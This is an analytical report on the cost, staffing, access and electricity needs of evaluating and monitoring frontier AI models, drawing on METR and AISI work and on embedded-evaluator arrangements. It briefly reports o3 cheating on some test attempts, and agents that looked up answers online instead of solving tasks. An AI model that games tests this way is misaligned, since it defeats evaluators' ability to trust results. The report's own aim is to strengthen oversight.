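*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar effect in cybersecurity. Models solved about 8% of tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate increased by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the last. Individual runs were still affordable, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600 per model.

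The token limit also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's cyber suite, which takes people 12 hours.

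McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, raised the limits on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a code terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
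| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, the models hardly improved with over 600 times the usual token budget, so more tokens seem to make little difference there. On the two software benchmarks, the gains were small because the usual limits were already high. AISI reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

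The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. A model could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. Someone who can't recognise the correct answer would get less from the model than these scores suggest, although an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. More computation can also reduce accuracy, as a higher reasoning setting did in most of the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made with 2025 models.

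AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for models to succeed, falls as they begin to succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Its lowest point indicates what an attacker with limited funds might spend. A government or a rich criminal group could afford more, so a tester who stopped there could miss what they would achieve.

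### Long tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates this by running the model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate. For this, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails, and such tasks have become scarce.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that succeeds at one more of these five tasks raises its success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

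The uncertainty was already large for shorter horizons. According to METR, the true value can often be half or twice the estimate, and other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the results for recent models by up to 35%. AISI's cyber suite has reached a similar limit. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks, so the suite can't measure the task length at which they would begin to fail.

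Adding longer tasks means finding experts to do them. METR averages only the times of people who complete a task successfully, so failed attempts add cost but provide no time to average. If METR wanted three successful times for each task, paid experts $100 an hour, and half of them failed after working the full time, a 16-hour task would cost $9,600 to measure and a 40-hour task $24,000. Thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $720,000.

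METR has timed humans on only a few of its long tasks. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks. This saves money but makes the results less certain. If experts guess that a 20-hour task takes 40 hours, a model that completes it will appear more capable than it is.

Inference for long tasks is expensive as well. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. If 50 million tokens cost $60, about the most that AISI paid for a cyber run, a billion would cost $1,200. Running 30 such tasks five times each would cost $180,000. Testers can reuse a human baseline for later models, but they have to pay for inference again with each model.

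A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

### The price of ruling out rare failures

Showing that a model can do something may take only one successful run. Showing that it almost never does something takes many runs.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

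(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The same rule gave the 300 and 30,000 checks needed to test an AI reviewer's approvals. Lowering this upper limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $100 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
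| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $30 million | $300 million |

If one run fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 runs. Even if that claim is true, a developer whose agents run a million sessions a day could still have up to 100 failures a day.

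The runs also have to resemble real use and be independent. Repeating 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 runs, but if a failure depends entirely on the situation, the tester has tried only 100 situations and can rule out only a failure rate above about 3%. Writing thousands of different realistic tasks may cost more than running them.

Small samples are also weak evidence about capabilities. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. (With so few runs, the exact formula gives a lower figure than 3/n.) An attacker who can try 20 times may therefore get a success that the five test runs missed.

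### Testing time

Money can speed up testing only up to a point. Kapoor and colleagues cut running times from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. But a 72-hour attempt still takes three days, however many others run alongside it. If testers find a fault in the environment, they have to fix it and start again. Three rounds with a day of repairs between them take 11 days, not counting the time needed to analyse the final results.

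In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the account to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers now had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

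OpenAI had promised specialised tests of its models, such as whether they could help people make biological weapons. These tests require custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing earlier versions of models that it was still developing.

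OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the released ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the reduction, because scripted tests can run in parallel. It is a weaker explanation for the specialised tests, which depend on experts and extra training.

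Some testers had only days, but The Decoder reports that METR's evaluation of o3, one of the models in question, lasted three weeks. METR found that the model cheated on about 1–2% of its test attempts. At a rate of 1%, a tester with time for only 20 runs would have had an 82% chance of seeing no cheating.

By November 2025, OpenAI was giving some outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offered all of them payment or credits to use its models. Early access gives testers more time, but they then have to show that their results still apply to the final version. The post does not commit OpenAI to a minimum testing period. Safety concerns have since delayed some work at developers, including a training run at Anthropic.

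### Cheaper methods

Evaluators can save money by running fewer tests. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) simulates a buyer who wants to choose a coding agent but can afford only 1% to 25% of a full evaluation. The buyer pays for results task by task, then picks the agent with the highest estimated accuracy among those cheap enough to run. In adaptive versions, early results guide the choice of later tests, so the buyer can stop spending on agents that are clearly worse.

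This suits a buyer for whom the second-best agent would do nearly as well, but it doesn't help much with rare failures. A tester needs 30,000 clean runs to put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Doing only 5% of those runs would give at most 1,500 clean ones, enough for a limit of 1 in 500.

Testers can also stop runs early. *EarlyEval* trains classifiers to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while preserving the agents' success rates and rankings, even for agents the classifiers had not seen in training. But a new model may recover from a position in which older ones always failed. Early stopping could miss results like AISI's late successes, which came only after 10 million tokens. Letting a random share of the apparently hopeless runs continue would show how often this happens.

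AISI is looking for ways to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. On cyber tasks, performance rises steadily with each doubling of the budget, so AISI can extrapolate from that trend. But testers can't tell from the trend where performance will level off, and they would need some runs at large budgets to check the prediction.

Testers can also learn more from runs they have already paid for. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs from four of their benchmarks. They found agents that looked up the answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that test data had leaked to one agent, but only after they had spent a significant amount on its runs. The scores alone would not have revealed these problems. Automated auditing adds little to the cost of testing, but it can't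 show how a model would behave in situations that nobody tested.

Sharing results spares others from paying for the same runs. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them, an experiment that few outsiders could afford to repeat. It shared the methods and results with outside assessors, who reviewed them over several weeks, and it changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations.

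Reviewers who rely on the developer's runs also inherit any weaknesses in them. If the developer set the token limit too low or did too little elicitation, reviewers may learn from the logs only that the model failed. Outsiders could check for this by repeating a random 5% of the tests with a larger budget. With ten times the budget per run, that would cost up to half as much as the original evaluation.

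## The budgets of outside evaluators and government agencies

Outside evaluators need their own money to repeat a developer's tests, and METR now has far more than before. In August 2026 the nonprofit announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* puts METR's total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million. The comparison may exaggerate the growth, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. Still, $71 million is almost 100 times the $720,000 estimated earlier for human baselines on thirty 40-hour tasks.

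### Budgets and workloads

METR's earlier funding included a share of about $38 million that the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed in 2024. The research institute RAND (2024) announced that it and METR would use the money to develop tests and run them on each new generation of frontier systems. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. The largest sums come from Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will do the evaluating (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

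| Organisation | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million in contributions | 2024 |
| RAND and METR jointly | about $38 million committed | October 2024 |
| METR | about $71 million committed | Six months to August 2026 |
| Vals AI | $40 million funding round | August 2026 |
| Accenture | at least $1 billion expected | Five years from September 2026 |
| Anthropic | at least $1 billion expected | Five years from September 2026 |

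METR's $71 million equals about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's $1 billion, spread evenly, would provide $200 million a year for evaluation capacity, or about 1% of what it was then spending on compute. An evaluator does not need to match a developer's budget, because it examines only part of the developer's work. But developers could fund much more outside evaluation with a small fraction of what they spend on compute.

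METR's workload has grown along with its income. Its list of updates shows eight reviews, evaluations and tests of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and systems between March and early November 2026. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each employee cost $600,000 a year, including benefits and office space, 50 people would cost $30 million a year, and the new commitments would last a little over two years. A staff of 150 would cost $90 million a year, so funding would soon limit METR if it could hire that many people.

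### Limits that money doesn't remove

METR has so far had trouble hiring staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. But a developer can also offer shares, and shares in a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the salary. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, and an evaluator who held a developer's shares would have a reason to judge it leniently.

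Evaluators also need access to the models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose a classification of access methods so that evaluators and developers can describe the access they have agreed on.

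Outside evaluators depend heavily on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights. An evaluator can buy ordinary use of a closed model once it is on sale, but it can't buy access to an unreleased version, a version with fewer safeguards, or the full chain of thought.

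Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training, which would require more staff and months of access instead of the few weeks before a release.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It could probably afford the inference for its tests. At the earlier estimate of $180,000 for running 30 very long tasks five times each, ten such exercises a year would cost $1.8 million. Everyday research would cost more: if 50 people each used $600 of inference a day, like the median researcher at OpenAI, the bill would be about $7.5 million a year. OpenAI's heaviest users each exceed $7,000 a day,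 and at that rate the bill would be nearly $90 million. As evaluators hand more of their own work to agents, they will find it harder to give up free tokens.

Some tests need materials that only a few sellers offer. One evaluator told Axios that to check responsibly whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million. A flaw also loses its value for testing once the vendor publishes a fix, because later models may have been trained on information about it.

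Evaluators with confidential access also have to spend resources on security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, and its staff discuss unreleased models only by codename. It also has to defend its computers against attackers, who earlier in 2026 stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Tests that draw on classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, need staff with a security clearance, which only a government can grant.

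### Access in three evaluations

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what a developer may provide. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual restrictions, and access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR ran the models through OpenAI's developer API, so the inference used OpenAI's chips. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

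A year earlier, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Evaluators may need such information from developers because testing can't produce it.

An investigation of the Hugging Face incident gave outsiders closer access for a much shorter time. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Together they worked at most 18 person-days, which would cost about $43,000 at the $600,000 a year assumed above. METR could have paid for ten times as much work, but it needed OpenAI's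 permission to do more.

### Government agencies

Governments can solve the access problem by law, though most have not. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote that on 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office would become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, but only with developers' agreement.

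The US government has moved closer to guaranteed access. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs it to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access, similar to the four weeks METR had with GPT-5. This time limit makes it more important for an agency to already have specialists on staff, because anyone hired in the second month arrives too late to evaluate that model. The limit also restricts which tests an agency can run. The 72-hour attempts in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark would easily fit within 30 days, but several rounds of preparing, testing and repairing a new environment might not.

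An agency's total budget is a poor measure of its testing capacity. The EU AI Office has to enforce rules as well as assess models, and AISI also pays outside organizations for work. AISI helps fund METR, which earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Paying outsiders gives an agency expertise it may be unable to recruit at civil-service salaries. But if agencies and developers all rely on the same few dozen specialists, extra public money may raise the specialists' pay more than it increases the number of evaluations.

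### Who pays and who chooses

The simplest way to fund an evaluator is to charge the developer a fee. The evaluator's income then grows with the amount of AI to evaluate, and it doesn't have to persuade donors or a parliament to fund it. But an evaluator that depends on fees may lose its next contract if it publishes an unfavourable report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that such contracts can create a conflict of interest (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

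*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing showing that financial dependence biases auditors' findings in favour of managers. It also gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Owning shares in an AI developer or hoping for a job there can bias an assessor in the same way, so a rule against fees would not be enough by itself.

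Philanthropic funding keeps an evaluator's income separate from its verdicts, and METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But donors may have strong views about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks. *Quién está detrás de METR* (Infobae, 2026) lists organisations linked to the movement among METR's donors, and several former employees of AI developers among its staff. These ties make it easier for a company or a politician to dismiss METR's findings, though they don't show that the findings are wrong. Donors can also stop giving, and their money doesn't give an evaluator the right to examine a model.

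A publicly funded evaluator does not need to please a client or a donor, but it depends on a government that may want its country's AI companies to grow quickly. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. An agency under such a government may find it hard to ask for a larger budget or publish an embarrassing result. But a public agency is the only kind of evaluator that a law can give powers to inspect and punish companies.

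Under a pooled levy, all developers pay into one fund, which then pays the evaluators, so no developer can punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending for 2026 would raise about $68 million, assuming OpenAI spends what it plans to and Anthropic continues at its rate from the first half of the year. That is nearly as much as METR raised in its record six months.

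Businesses have shared the cost of safety inspection before. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, from which today's TÜV inspection companies grew. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers and charges them fees.

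A levy protects evaluators' independence only if the developers don't jointly control the fund, because they could all prefer a small budget and lenient evaluators. Who chooses the evaluator and who can end the work probably matter as much as who pays for it. A developer that paid a compulsory fee to an evaluator chosen by a regulator would have less influence than one that paid nothing but could select the evaluator and approve its report.

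### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Several of these problems arose together in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and talk directly to employees, which outsiders with only an interface to the finished model can't do.

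On 18 September Anthropic named Faculty as its first partner and said it would pay for Accenture's contribution directly because the work was urgent. It also said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that both statements appeared in the same announcement.

The arrangement fits poorly with the standards Anthropic set out a month later. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes four standards: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. Independence includes having no financial dependence on the company. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it may not depend heavily on one contract. But it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and would lose some of that work if an alarming report put customers off AI.

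METR has avoided taking payment, and OpenAI paid it nothing for investigating the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic said in September that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds to try out parts of embedded evaluation. Working unpaid meant METR had no fee to lose, but it still had to negotiate over what it could publish.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both companies had already publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

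Some of the protections under discussion would take up scarce staff. One would have a developer's employees observe the evaluators. Another would stop evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another, so each developer would need its own team of evaluators. METR has six people at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Teams of that size at six companies would take 36 people, most of METR's staff.

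The agreement METR reached with Anthropic in October is more generous than the terms reported earlier that month. METR's team has company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly object to.

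Newer partners have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand those rights after the review. Until then, the evaluators that most need to establish themselves have the strongest reason to keep the company happy.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. Shared standards would particularly help small organisations, each of which otherwise has to bargain separately with a company that has far more lawyers and can choose another evaluator.

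### Whether enough auditors exist

Demand for auditors is likely to rise. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that signed it faces no legal penalty for choosing a small audit team or giving it little time.

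Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California has passed laws to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. It also asked a group of experts to recommend whether to require embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

By a rough estimate, staffing need not prevent annual audits. If each of the six companies that signed the accord needed ten auditors for three months a year, the work would occupy 15 people full time, but 60 would have to work at once if all six audits fell in the same quarter. Embedding six people at each company all year would take 36 people. Rules against working for rival developers would also raise the number of people needed.

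Finding people with the right skills is harder. An accounting or consulting firm can probably supply staff to check whether a developer followed its own procedures, kept complete records and fixed known faults. Far fewer people can tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability being tested or because the testers gave it poor tools. Kevin Werbach, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now".

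The methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model's behavior outside the test settings. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but an AI auditor may first have to work out what counts as good evidence. By 2028 there may be enough firms willing to sign an audit, but the number able to challenge a developer's technical claims will depend mostly on how many specialists leave the developers or train by then.

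### Reviewing the developer's evidence

An audit needs fewer people if the evaluator leaves most of the testing to the developer, which already has the chips, the models and the staff who know how to run them. A handful of experts can then check the developer's evidence for weak assumptions, missing tests and conclusions that the results don't support.

METR is shifting from reports on models toward reviews of developers' risk reports and tests of their monitoring systems. It published nine reports on models in 2025 but only two in the first ten months of 2026, when it also completed five such reviews or tests. In one exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Few evaluations could produce as much useful information from three weeks of one person's time.

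The saving can be large in ordinary testing too. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 tests at $100 each, or $3 million in total, and reports no failures. An evaluator picks 300 at random and spends 20 minutes checking each. At $300 an hour, the 100 hours of review cost $30,000, or 1% of the cost of the tests. If the evaluator finds no grading errors in the 300, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the runs were wrongly graded, as with an AI reviewer's approvals.

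However, 1% of 30,000 runs is 300, and a few unnoticed failures would undermine a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. To confirm such a claim, the evaluator would have to check every run or trust the developer's grading.

The evaluator also has to know that it has seen all the relevant evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. In its updated review, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of staff. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this information out. Its judgment of the argument was useful, but readers had to trust both organisations for much of the evidence.

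Interviews with employees could reveal tests that a developer left out, and would use almost no compute. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, but employees must feel safe enough to speak. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If employees won't speak, a reviewer who depends on the developer's evidence would lose one of the few ways to check it.

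Reviews also take time, so a careful one may be out of date by the time it is published. METR published its assessment of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, more than six weeks after its summary of tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. An examiner doesn't repeat all of a bank's calculations, but the bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, and the regulator can punish the bank for withholding records. A small body could oversee a large developer similarly if it had comparable powers and enough compute to rerun a random sample of the tests. If it has only the developer's permission, it can do a good review only of what the developer agrees to show.

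## How electricity limits and informs oversight

Electricity limits how many chips a developer can run, and so how much monitoring it can add without giving up other work. A meter on a power cable can also provide evidence that outside evaluators mostly lack, because it can show something about what a chip is doing without relying on the operator's records.

### From a token to the grid connection

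A monitor with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations to read one token, which takes half a millisecond on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that power, reading a token uses about 0.65 joules. Reading a billion tokens uses about 180 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $15 at US industrial prices.

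That is the monitor's total energy use, but a data centre's limit applies to power, the rate at which it uses energy. A monitor that reads a million tokens a second needs 500 of these chips and 650 kilowatts for as long as it runs.

The IT load of a data centre is the power that its servers and network equipment draw. The site also needs power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT load. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.14 for AI data centres, so the monitor's 650 kilowatts become about 740 at the grid connection. A site with a 100 MW connection can run about 88 MW of IT equipment, which its monitors have to share with the site's other workloads.

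### The cost of 20 MW of monitoring

Suppose a developer's agents use 100 MW for inference and monitoring adds 20%, the overhead OpenAI estimated in August. If the monitors run on similar chips at similar intensity, they need another 20 MW. Over a year (8,760 hours), they use about 175 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which costs about $14 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Cooling and other extra power raise the totals to about 200 GWh and $16 million.

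The equipment costs far more than the electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

| Cost of 20 MW of monitoring | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity for one year, without cooling | $14 million |
| Electricity for one year, with cooling | $16 million |
| Capital cost of IT hardware | $600 million |
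| Other capital costs | $280 million |

Other estimates of the capital cost differ, but not enough to change the comparison. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. At those rates, 20 MW would cost $700 million to $1.2 billion.

Epoch AI also spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment, so that it can be compared with yearly bills. In its model of a one-gigawatt US data centre, the total cost is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $170 million for 20 MW. The model's assumptions about price and use imply that electricity makes up about 7% of this, so doubling electricity prices would raise the cost of the monitors by only about 7%. The life of the chips affects the cost much more. The yearly cost of 20 MW would be about $260 million if the chips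 lasted three years and $140 million if they lasted seven.

Waiting for power can also cost more than the electricity. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. In proportion, the same delay to 20 MW of capacity would cost over $100 million, about as much as seven years of electricity for the monitors.

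The scarcity of powered chips matters much more to oversight than the electricity bill, because a developer that can afford the chips can afford to run them. But it may lack a site with enough power for them, and then monitors displace other work. If that capacity served customers instead, $170 million of it would bring in more than $1 billion a year at Anthropic's average revenue for each dollar of serving cost.

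### Power supply in 2026

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, which would raise their share of the world's electricity from 1.5% to about 3%. The monitors in the example would use less than 0.04% of what data centres used in 2025, so the world has plenty of energy for oversight, but delivering it to a particular site on time is difficult.

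Data centres' electricity demand is growing faster than grids usually expand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it grew 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew 3%. Enlit World, citing the same research, reports 50% growth for AI-focused data centres. The energy needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are using AI more and giving it tasks that take more energy.

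Access to power can change abruptly. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited every project. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large users had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) puts the state's record peak demand at 91 gigawatts. Developers will probably never build many of these projects, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warns landowners that a place in the queue does not guarantee development. But the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), also postponed a study of how much power it could allocate to the first batch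 of large projects.

By November, 93% of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions about their effects on local communities. State environmental regulators then resumed work on permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. But an environmental permit does not give a project a grid connection. ERCOT planned to present its full findings on 10 December, and the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules (Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

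A freeze on new sites delays both the agents planned for those sites and their monitors, so it does not by itself lower the share of AI activity that a developer monitors. The freeze matters more to a developer that wants to extend monitoring at a site already near its power limit.

Some of these sites may have unused power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which inference left about 21% of the rated power free, compared with about 3% for training. If a site's inference servers were rated at 100 MW in total, the spare 21 MW would be just enough for the monitors in the example. The developer would still have to buy the chips and would need a way to reduce the load if agents and monitors were all busy at once.

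### What a power-limited operator would cut

Suppose a site runs 100 MW of agents and 20 MW of monitors, and then loses 12 MW. The operator could take all 12 MW from the monitors, which would lose 60% of their power while the agents kept working as before. Or it could cut the agents by 10 MW and the monitors by 2 MW. Each remaining agent would be monitored as much as before, but the site would do 10% less work. If 40 MW of the agents were doing research and the operator wanted to spare its customers, it would have to cut that research by a quarter.

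Live inference, which answers customers' requests, is the hardest computing work to postpone. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power-systems research, describes it as effectively impossible to reschedule because users are waiting. The review describes training as a fairly steady industrial load, with thousands of chips running near their rated power for days or months. An operator can pause a training run, but then all of those chips stop making progress on it.

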